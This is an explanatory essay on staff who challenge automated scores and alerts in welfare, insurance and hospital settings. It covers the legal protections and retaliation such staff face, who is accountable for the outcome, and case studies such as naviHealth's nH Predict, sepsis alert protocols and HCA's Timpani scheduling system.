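# Staff who challenge automated decisions: retaliation, legal protection and who answers for the outcome

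## How an automated output becomes an institution's decision

Public agencies, hospitals, insurers and employers use software to sort the people they deal with. The software turns records about a person into an automated output, such as a score, prediction, flag or recommendation. An employee usually receives that output, and her employer expects her to act on it. Most outputs go unchallenged, but sometimes the employee has reason to think one is wrong, because she knows something the software had no field for or because one of the records belongs to somebody else. What she can then do depends on her employer's rules, the design of the software and the law where she works. If someone is harmed, several parties might have to answer for it: the company that built or supplied the system (the vendor), the organisation that used it in its own decisions (the deployer), the managers in between,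 and the employee herself.

### One claim, from data to letter

In an invented example, Mr Dolan, a 58-year-old roofer with a damaged spine, applies to a welfare agency for a disability benefit. The online form asks how far he can walk and accepts only a number of metres. He enters 200, which he can manage on a good day. On most days he does not get past his own gate, and he attaches a letter from his physiotherapist that describes this. The software cannot use the letter. It combines the 200 with his age, his diagnosis and his hospital visits into a score out of 100. He scores 41, and the agency pays the benefit only for scores of 50 or more. He would have scored 56 if he had entered 20 metres.

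A caseworker, Ms Hughes, sees the 41 on her screen with the words "refusal recommended" beside it. She can also open the physiotherapist's letter. If she accepts the recommendation, it becomes the agency's decision and has legal effect. The agency's system then prints a letter to Mr Dolan that reads, "We have decided that you do not qualify." It gives him a deadline for appeal but does not mention the 200 metres.

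Several people could have stopped this. The vendor's designers chose a box that takes one number, and they could have tested the form on people whose condition changes from day to day. The officials who bought the system could have insisted on that test before paying. They also set the cut-off at 50 and decided whether caseworkers may depart from the result. Ms Hughes's manager has never heard of Mr Dolan, but she sees hundreds of files and would probably be the first to see a run of back-pain refusals overturned on appeal. She also decides how much time each file gets. Ms Hughes is the only person in the chain with both the score and the physiotherapist's letter in front of her, so she has the best chance of catching the mistake in this file, but she has almost no power over its cause. If Mr Dolan appeals, an appeal body can reverse the refusal, probably after he has gone months without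 the money, but the box on the form will stay the same.

Ms Hughes may also miss it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what it fails to flag. EU legislators thought the risk serious enough to name in the AI Act, the union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a "high-risk" system should, among other things, be aware of this tendency.

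### Four ways of resisting

Suppose Ms Hughes does notice, and thinks the 41 is wrong. She can override it, refuse to use the system, object inside the agency or blow the whistle. The simplest option is to override it, which means setting aside the recommendation in this one case and awarding the benefit. If the agency gives caseworkers that power, she is doing her job, but she has still put her name to a departure from the score. If Mr Dolan turns out to be fit for work, the mistake is hers, whereas a wrong refusal would have looked like the system's. Some employers also set an adherence target, a performance measure of how closely an employee's decisions match the output. Each override then counts against her, whether or not she was right.

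Correcting an input is ordinary use of the system, though it can look like an override. Ms Hughes could ring Mr Dolan, change the 200 to 20, and accept the 56 that the software then returned. But this works only because the error was in the data. If the 200 were accurate and the formula gave walking distance too much weight, she could get the right result only by entering something she knew to be false, and her employer could then accuse her of falsifying a record.

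She might instead refuse to use the system at all and assess every claim by hand. Article 14, in the version the European Commission publishes, covers deciding "not to use" a system as well as overriding its output, but only "in any particular situation", so the wording fits one doubtful file better than a standing refusal. An employer is likely to treat a standing refusal as disobedience, however good her individual decisions are.

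Objecting internally breaks no instruction. Ms Hughes can write to her manager that the form misreads people with fluctuating conditions, even if she followed the score in Mr Dolan's case. The risk to her takes longer to appear. Her manager now has written notice of a fault and may resent her for it. If nothing changes, her memo proves that she knew about the fault while she kept sending the letters.

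Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Ms Hughes does this when she tells an ombudsman that the agency has known for a year that its form produces wrongful refusals and has carried on. Some ethicists define the term more narrowly. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who goes to a party, internal or external, whom he or she is not authorised to contact. Ms Hughes's memo to her manager would fall outside that definition, but it might meet the wider one if it described wrongdoing or danger. The difference matters because statutes that forbid punishing whistleblowers cover only a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and form meet the law's conditions. Ms Hughes may also have to hand over Mr Dolan's medical details to prove her point, which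 exposes her to a charge of breaching confidentiality, a risk the other acts need not involve.

Staff who challenge an automated output may face retaliation, meaning a harmful employment action taken because they objected, refused or reported. The employer's stated reason will depend on what they did: poor figures after overrides, disobedience after a refusal, a bad attitude after a memo, or a breach of confidence after a call to the ombudsman.

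### Accountability, blame, liability and discipline

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an ombudsman, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

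Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which covers orders, directives and financial incentives that steer conduct in advance. An instruction to follow the score is control in his sense. It binds Ms Hughes tightly but doesn't require anyone to explain the score of 41 to Mr Dolan.

Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted badly. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to a legal penalty. Workplace discipline is action an employer takes against an employee, and it need not coincide with any of the others. Suppose Ms Hughes overrides the score of 41 and auditors later agree with her, but her manager gives her a warning because she departed from the score too often that quarter. She faces discipline, although nobody has grounds to blame or sue her. The head of the agency, who took office last month, has to explain the wrongful refusals to a parliamentary committee.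 She is accountable for them although she did nothing wrong. A court may order the agency to pay Mr Dolan compensation without finding that any one employee behaved badly. One of the vendor's designers knew that the number box would mislead people and kept quiet to meet a deadline. He deserves blame but faces no consequences, because no forum has ever heard of him.

Cases like the designer's are common and are known as the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. Bovens writes that forums can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate. Legal and administrative forums often choose the organisation, which spares them from having to identify individuals. When he wrote, however,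 most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability. Automation adds more contributors, some of them outside the agency's chain of command, because the vendor's staff do not report to the minister. Philosophers argue over whether this can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, or whether blame falls on the nearest human operator, whom Madeleine Clare Elish describes as a moral crumple zone.

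### Decision support and automatic decisions

The agency would probably describe Mr Dolan's system as decision support, meaning that the software recommends and a person decides. In an automatic decision, the output takes effect without anyone's judgement. The difference depends on what people do with the output, so the same software can be used either way. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a recommended job candidate whom humans will then evaluate, and add that if such recommendations "are automatically applied, they become decisions."

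Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the phrase to mean that the person involved should review every decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. Spot checks are not enough, and neither entering the data nor designing the system counts. By this standard, Ms Hughes's click is meaningful involvement if she opens the physiotherapist's letter, understands how the score arises and may disagree with it. With the same job title and software,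 she would not meet the standard if she clicked through sixty files an hour or had no button for disagreeing.

The ICO looked at how more than 30 employers use automated tools in recruitment and found that employers often relied on them without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). The sample is small and limited to recruitment, so it doesn't show how often this happens in welfare offices or hospitals.

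The EU's highest court has also looked beyond the formal label. *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and passes the figure to others. Although the lender formally decides on the loan, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the facts given by the German court that referred the case, which said a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If Ms Hughes and her colleagues accept nearly every recommended refusal, a lawyer for Mr Dolan could make a similar argument.

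A current dispute of this kind in Australia concerns the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, assessors who visit or call older people have entered what they learn into the tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels for care at home. Formally, people called "assessment delegates" decide the level, but they must follow criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The trade news site HelloCare (2026) reported that assessors cannot change the level, even when their clinical judgement is that it is wrong. The minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as Egan (2026) recorded in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Assessors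 do still provide the input, but the complaint is about the algorithm's output. Under the ICO's draft test, which has no force in Australia, supplying data would not make an assessor's involvement meaningful.

Assessors had reason to expect more, because a May 2025 workforce guide let them accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). But *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override was made before the 2024–25 budget. If both accounts are right, the guide described a power that officials had decided to withdraw about a year earlier. The department has since moved to let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call this a workaround, since assessors may correct the 200,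 in Ms Hughes's terms, but still may not overrule the 41.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Mr Dolan's 41 could come from two different kinds of software. In a rule-based system, people write the steps in advance. For example, a walking distance above 50 metres earns no points and anything less earns fifteen. Someone wrote each rule, and anyone with the rulebook can find a wrong one. In a learned system, programmers supply, say, 80,000 old claims and the caseworkers' decisions on them, and a machine-learning program finds which features went with refusal. If past caseworkers were too hard on people with bad backs, the learned model can reproduce their harshness even though nobody wrote it down as a rule.

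The law sometimes depends on this difference. The AI Act excludes systems that run only on rules people have defined, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page. But the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, count some expert systems as AI because they draw inferences from knowledge that specialists encoded, and exclude very simple statistical predictors that do learn. In Australia, the department insists that its aged-care tool is a rule-based process and not AI, HelloCare reported. That may well be right, but the assessor still cannot change the result.

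Several of the best-known scandals over automated decisions involved no machine learning. Horizon was accounting software, and the UK Post Office used its figures to prosecute its own branch operators over missing money. Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment where the average did not match what they had reported. The royal commission on the scheme described its automation as "a system of business rules" and extremely rigid, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. According to extracts in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the scheme issued debts based on wrong data "with no review", and the commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

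These cases bear on AI because only the way the output is produced differs. A caseworker sees the same score of 41 whether it came from a rule or a model, and she has the same manager, the same minutes per file and the same letter to send. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) argued that the Robodebt findings should guide how government agencies use AI. The means of challenging an output carry over less easily. A critic of Robodebt could point to the averaging and explain in a sentence why it was wrong, but an employee who doubts a model's score may have no such step to point to, only the claimant's circumstances and her own judgement of them.

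## How employers make staff follow the output

An employer can make an automated output binding by removing the means of disagreeing with it, as the Australian health department did with its aged-care tool. Other employers let staff disagree but discourage them from doing so. Managers can set targets for how often staff follow the output, or require a superior's permission or a written explanation for each override. They can also assign so many files that staff have no time to question any one of them, or discipline staff whose overrides turn out to be wrong. An employer that does all of this can still say that its software only advises, because no rule forbids disagreement.

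The fullest evidence concerns naviHealth, a company that managed rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 through its Optum division. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents and messages and interviewed former employees, most of whom asked for anonymity. They focused on nH Predict, a tool that forecast how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

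### The forecast and the target

A naviHealth case manager typed a patient's diagnosis and other medical problems into nH Predict and answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The software compared the answers with a database of 6 million earlier patients and returned an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, it forecast 16.6 days. Unlike Robodebt, which applied written rules, nH Predict made statistical predictions from past cases. When Ross and Herman wrote about it, naviHealth had published no study of their accuracy.

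The case manager followed the patient's progress and either asked for more time or recommended that payment stop. One of naviHealth's physician reviewers made the final decision. The company relied on this division of labour when it answered STAT, saying that the tool served "as a guide" to inform families and caregivers about the help a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria.

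The internal documents show how managers judged the case managers. For 2022, naviHealth set them a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast, and for 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. One case manager's written goals for 2023 included a variance of "<1% overall" to "ensure appropriate utilization". A presentation to a larger group of employees showed the group's monthly results against the target, along with the number of patients they handled each day and the share they had spoken to in person. The group met the target early in 2023, but its variance rose above the limit in the summer.

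Under this adherence target, a case manager's figures got worse if they persuaded the physician reviewer to approve another week of care for a stroke patient who needed it.

### How much room 1% leaves

For a patient with a 20-day forecast, the 2022 target of 3% equals a little over 14 hours, and the 2023 target of 1% equals 4 hours and 48 minutes. If the 2023 limit had applied to each patient separately, one extra day would have been five times the amount allowed.

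Ross and Herman explain that naviHealth calculated the variance across patients rather than individually, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay a total of 101. One case manager had 27 patients on the list when STAT visited. If each had a 20-day forecast, the total would be 540 days and the case manager would have 5.4 days to spare, enough to give one patient five more days if the other 26 left on time.

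Serious complications use up this allowance quickly. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days but who had been prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. A 16-day overrun equals the entire 1% allowance for 80 patients with 20-day forecasts.

The 2023 goals included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If naviHealth counted these at their actual length, a patient who went back to hospital on day 5 of a 20-day forecast would free up 15 days for other patients and improve the case manager's figures, even though that patient had got sicker.

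Case managers can also miss the target by chance, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose that actual stays scatter around a 20-day forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days, a figure invented for this example. A case manager with 27 patients at a time would see about 40 in a month and 490 in a year. The standard error of the average overrun is 8 days divided by the square root of the number of patients, or about 1.3 days for the month and 0.36 days for the year. With an allowance of only 0.2 days, more than four in ten case managers would miss the target by chance in any given month, and about three in ten over the year. Fewer would miss it if stays varied less. But recovery times after strokes and major surgery vary widely, so a supervisor who reads a monthly overrun of 2% as poor work would often be wrong.

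Accounts differ on whom the target applied to. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure used company-wide data and was one of several measures. She said that supervisors looked into the reasons when a case manager missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. That last claim is consistent with a target calculated in aggregate. The claim about company-wide data is harder to reconcile with a document that listed the figure among one case manager's own goals, or with former employees who said that supervisors fixated on their personal numbers. An aggregate target can still affect individual patients, because a case manager can meet it only through decisions about when particular patients leave.

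### Asking permission

Staff had begun complaining before the target reached 1%. In 2021, naviHealth employees covering at least two states noticed physician reviewers ending payment for seriously ill patients whom the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. In two of the cases they raised, the patient still needed days of intravenous antibiotics on the forecast discharge date. Medicare classes intravenous treatment as skilled care, which it normally covers. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, told STAT that without all the details she could not say whether the denials broke Medicare law, although her organisation had helped patients win similar appeals.

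When the employees pressed for an explanation, a supervisor answered that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor told them to keep documenting their cases as well as they could and said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated patients. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company trained reviewers to read the whole file and had not been aware of the complaints, although the messages show that at least one supervisor had heard them.

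The rule that a physician must decide before payment stops is meant to protect patients. At naviHealth, it also meant that a case manager who disagreed with the forecast needed someone else's agreement to act on her view. The former case managers interviewed by STAT said reviewers refused most of their requests for more time. Other former employees said managers questioned whether staff who kept asking needed retraining.

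naviHealth used the same arrangement for admissions, in that case through written rules. Until November 2023, its frontline clinicians could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed this and said that it did not know its denial rates. It explained the rule by the complexity of the cases, and said it dropped the rule after an internal review found that frontline staff could handle more of them.

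Managers also told case managers what to say when others disagreed with the forecast. A training document from soon after the takeover included a reply to nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to leave: the forecast already compared the patient with similar people around the country, so "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the wording was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Even if so, the burden of proof fell on the nurse rather than on naviHealth.

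Several former employees who described this pressure said that nH Predict helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported its use because it aimed to get patients home sooner, where most want to be and where infection is less likely. These employees objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

### The dismissal of Amber Lynch

In the spring of 2023, naviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia who worked for it as a case manager. She told STAT that the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and deadlines for filing documentation. It had first put her on a performance plan and given her opportunities to improve. Lynch said that meeting the numbers would have meant disregarding her patients' needs. UnitedHealth said that it considers many factors when it reviews a clinician's performance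 and does not rely only on the forecast length of stay.

Lynch herself gave both reasons, and STAT's reporting does not show which mattered more. She blamed the late records on her daily patient load, although an employer may reasonably expect staff to file records on time. Another case manager, whose list had grown from 27 patients to 40 during one recent week, similarly said it was impossible to process everything correctly and make every call. Heavy caseloads probably add to the pressure of an adherence target, because a discharge on the forecast date closes a file, whereas a request for more time keeps it open and needs supporting evidence. An employee who argues for many of her patients is therefore likely to fall behind on paperwork too, which gives her manager a second reason to discipline her, unrelated to the algorithm.

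Lynch also said that supervisors held patients' appeals against her. When a patient appealed the end of payment, the stay usually lasted several days longer, and managers tracked the number of appeals for each case manager. Her supervisor told her that her number was high and asked whether she was finding out why people appealed. She replied that they often did not feel safe going home. naviHealth said that it asked patients about their reasons so that it could deal with unresolved problems.

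In one of Lynch's cases, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not manage the stairs at home when his forecast discharge date arrived. Lynch said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support extending his stay. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained him to "butt bump", or go up and down the stairs sitting. The director of rehabilitation told her that he was not safe on the stairs and that nobody was going to teach him that.

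Families have since sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict. The documents establish that staff had a target and that it was tightened. The evidence that staff risked dismissal for missing it comes mainly from former employees, of whom only Lynch is named. UnitedHealth said the claim that it gives staff incentives to deny care with the tool is false.

### Sepsis alerts and the protocols behind them

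Hospitals more often enforce an output through a protocol, a fixed set of written steps that staff take once an alert appears. Protocols suit sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In these cases, a predictive model raises the alert.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal that software had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses vs. AI*. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and had not taken his leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back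 negative.

UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that the protocol is recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the physician. Beebe and the hospital therefore agree that a nurse who doubts an alert should call a physician, but disagree on whether she must. The exception for blatant breaches may explain part of this disagreement, because a nurse who skips a sepsis protocol cannot be certain that her managers would treat this as a use of judgement if the patient turned out to have sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review mentions no nurse whom UC Davis has disciplined for this.

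The negative test supports Beebe's reading of her patient, but one result is little evidence of how well the alert works. Any system designed to catch sepsis early will lead to some negative blood tests.

Following an alert can also be dangerous. In 2026, Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported the case of Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and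 repeated the instruction, but Hart refused.

A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. OR Manager (2025) summarised an earlier Associated Press report of what appears to be the same incident, in which the nurse was also pressured to comply until a physician stepped in. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The physician's intervention fits that description better than Hart's exchange with the charge nurse does, because she had authority over him and had turned the alert into an order, so he had to disobey her to disagree with the software. Scientific American mentions no discipline afterwards.

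Software can also loosen a protocol. A University of California article on nursing describes a time when every emergency patient went through the labour-intensive sepsis steps. An AI model now helps nurses set aside patients who are not seriously at risk, so they can concentrate on the others. A nurse who had worked under the old rule could reasonably see the model as giving her more discretion.

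Other hospitals require staff to check an alert without requiring them to act on it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. Kaiser replied that decisions stay with the care team and that it tests and monitors its systems. It has estimated that its Advance Alert system saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media. If that estimate is roughly right, the duty to check every alert is easy to defend, but it still takes Mitchell and his colleagues away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

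Beebe took part in one dispute that ended closer to the nurses' view. In 2023, UC Davis began trying out BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, also a California Nurses Association representative, asked for a formal discussion before it arrived, as the union's contract allowed. She felt that managers took the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. The alerts showed changes but not what they meant, and she often followed them up and found nothing. The hospital ran BioButton alongside its usual monitors, so it could compare them without anyone having to override anything. After about a year, it decided not to adopt the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

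### Timpani and the nurse's own schedule

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, developed Timpani with the data company Palantir. Timpani produces nurses' work schedules, so it governs their own time as well as their patients' care. It forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead. According to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), it then uses staff preferences, skills and scheduling rules to run millions of scenarios and find the best schedule for a unit. This sounds like a demand forecast combined with a search through written rules. HCA introduced Timpani at nine sites in 2023 and now uses it in more than 130 hospitals.

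*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, November 2026) examines the scheduling system Timpani for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones, who has spent a week looking for someone who can override the system. One of the real nurses, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri with the pseudonym Luke, said that nobody at his facility can change the schedules Timpani posts (El Financiero, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos*, 2026). A team in Nashville controls them, and staff can reach that team only through the app.

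HCA says that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patient care requires it. A 2025 HCA article describes a director in Tennessee who promised her staff that she would review the schedules for accuracy. HCA's account and Luke's may both be true of different hospitals, or managers at Luke's facility may have a power that they don't use or haven't told anyone about, but the result for Luke is the same. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, claims that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions altogether.

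The two sides also seem to be counting different things. HCA said in a 2025 article that Timpani met 98% of requests for days off. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) reports that Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told Wired she had asked to work 50 specific shifts over four months and the software gave her different ones more than half the time. If a nurse asks to work on Monday and gets Tuesday, that does not lower the days-off figure unless she had asked for Tuesday off. El Financiero reported that HCA has more recently described the 98% as the share of shift preferences that staff obtain. Retzloff's experience would be very unusual if that broader claim were accurate.

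The more serious allegation is that the schedules leave patients with too few nurses, or too few experienced ones. Retzloff described shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, so she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide the other nurses. In December 2026, nurses from HCA hospitals protested in Tampa, where Palantir has an office. The union said its survey of 256 Timpani users showed that the software made understaffed shifts more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, said that waits have grown longer and that nurses push back by telling managers the staffing is unsafe. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. No independent comparison of staffing before and after Timpani has settled the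 question.

AI Now's evidence is narrow too. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, then a workshop with about 60 people, and every participant belonged to National Nurses United. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are. HCA, which employs about 100,000 nurses, said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect. That criticism is correct about frequency, but a few detailed accounts can still show that some nurses don't know whom to ask for an override, which HCA could address by telling them.

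### What nurses report in surveys

Two larger surveys by National Nurses United asked nurses in general about overriding AI. In the earlier one, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Within that group, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Because the other 76% of the sample had not reported such a conflict, the 31% comes to roughly 78 nurses, or about 7% of all respondents.

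National Nurses United received more than 2,300 responses to its 2024 survey of members. Where employers used scores to predict a patient's outcome or risk, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images or sounds and produced assessments, of a wound for example, 29% said they could not change them. A nurse who cannot change a risk score does not always have to follow it, and may still call the physician if she thinks it is wrong. She may have less choice with scores for how ill a patient is, because some hospitals use these to predict how many hours of nursing the patient will need. Half of the respondents worked for an employer that did so, and 69% of those said the score did not match their own assessment.

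*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the most outspoken critics of hospital AI in the American labour movement. The union wants protection for nurses who override AI output, and members with a complaint may have been more likely to answer its survey. Its announcement gives no response rate, and the answers show what nurses say they are allowed to do, not what hospitals' written policies say. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for American nurses as a whole, but better evidence that rules differ widely among nurses, or at least that nurses believe they do.

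The hospitals' replies mostly concern formal authority. UC Davis says ultimate decisions rest with "the human physicians and nurses", and Kaiser says its AI tools do not make medical decisions. Both statements could be accurate, but a nurse could still find it hard to disagree with the output if she has to get permission first, write an explanation and account for her decision at her next review.

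Black Book Research, which is not a union, asked 202 nurses more directly about these burdens in August 2026, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. In the survey, 57% said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Another question found that 51% had employers who used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, by the nurses' own account. Only 38% felt safe overriding the AI. Even if Black Book chose its respondents at random, a sample of this size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

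In the same survey, 52% of nurses had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid a negative flag, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss, so their managers may hear less about the tools' mistakes.

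## Whether overrides are right, and why following is safer for the employee

An employer can defend restricting overrides on grounds of accuracy. If staff who depart from the output are usually wrong, patients and claimants do better when staff follow it. Researchers have tested this in courts, child protection and medicine, with mixed results. But an employee who doubts an output also has to consider how each possible mistake would affect her, and may therefore follow an output she believes is wrong.

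### The employee's calculation

A simple made-up model illustrates how this happens. Let p be Ms Hughes's estimate of the chance that Mr Dolan's score is wrong. F is her expected penalty for following a wrong score, and O is her expected penalty for overriding a correct one. She also incurs a penalty r for every override, even when she is right, because she has to write an explanation, ask permission or accept a worse figure against an adherence target like naviHealth's.

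If she follows the score, her expected cost is pF. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p)O + r. Overriding is the cheaper choice when pF is greater than (1 − p)O + r, which rearranges to:

p > (O + r) / (F + O)

Suppose both mistakes carry a penalty of 10 and an override carries no penalty of its own. The threshold is then 10/20, or 0.5, and Ms Hughes should override whenever she thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose F is 2, O is 10 and r is 1. The threshold rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. Even if she were 90% sure that the agency was about to refuse a man who qualifies, she would be safer accepting the refusal.

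F is likely to be small because it includes the chance that nobody finds out. If Mr Dolan doesn't appeal, his wrongful refusal looks the same in the agency's records as a correct one. Once r is as large as F, the threshold reaches 1, and overriding is never safer for her than following, even if she is certain the decision is wrong. A manager could bring this about without forbidding overrides, by demanding two pages of justification for each one and never checking the refusals.

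The gap between 0.5 and 0.92 harms claimants. Ms Hughes might have 100 files in which she correctly puts the chance of error at 80%. If she follows every score, 80 people get the wrong decision and her penalties come to 160. If she overrides them all, only 20 people get the wrong decision, but her penalties come to 300, with 200 for the 20 mistakes and 100 for the paperwork. Following the scores lowers her penalties but gives 60 more people the wrong decision.

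A high threshold is sometimes right for the person affected. When Melissa Beebe doubted the sepsis alert at UC Davis, a needless blood test was a much smaller harm than untreated sepsis would have been, so many patients would want a nurse to follow such an alert unless she was nearly certain it was wrong. A lower threshold may be right for Mr Dolan. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful award, and overriding has no other downside, Ms Hughes ought to override as soon as p passes 0.25. Problems arise when the penalties she faces don't match these harms.

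The model also assumes that her estimate of p is accurate. If the scores she calls 80% likely to be wrong are wrong only 40% of the time, most of her overrides will be mistakes and her manager has reason to discourage them. It would take evidence to establish whether employees are that overconfident.

### Call screeners who saw faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusual test. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score comes from models trained on past cases, which estimate how likely the children are to be removed from their home or to be the subject of another call. The worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If the risk of removal is scored 18 or higher, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval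 to close it.

For a time, some of the records fed to the models wrongly came through as zeros, so some scores on the screen were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals where the workers had a real choice.

Workers sent an investigator in 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but in only 57% of those where the fault had caused the label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and to around 30% of the rest. The investigators' own decisions support the workers' judgement. Of the families they visited whose scores were too low, investigators accepted more than half for services,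 compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers could do this because they heard the caller themselves and could open the county's records, where a family's history was still correct. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score on the screen, would do as well.

In this study, however, a "wrong" score means one that the software miscalculated. Workers could often spot these errors, but the study does not show that they could forecast a child's future better than a correctly calculated score. Workers also accepted most of the false mandatory labels, although some of those calls will have deserved an investigation anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool. They seem to have corrected individual cases without recognising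 the fault behind them. The paper suggests that they might have found the fault if the screen had shown the figures that went into the score.

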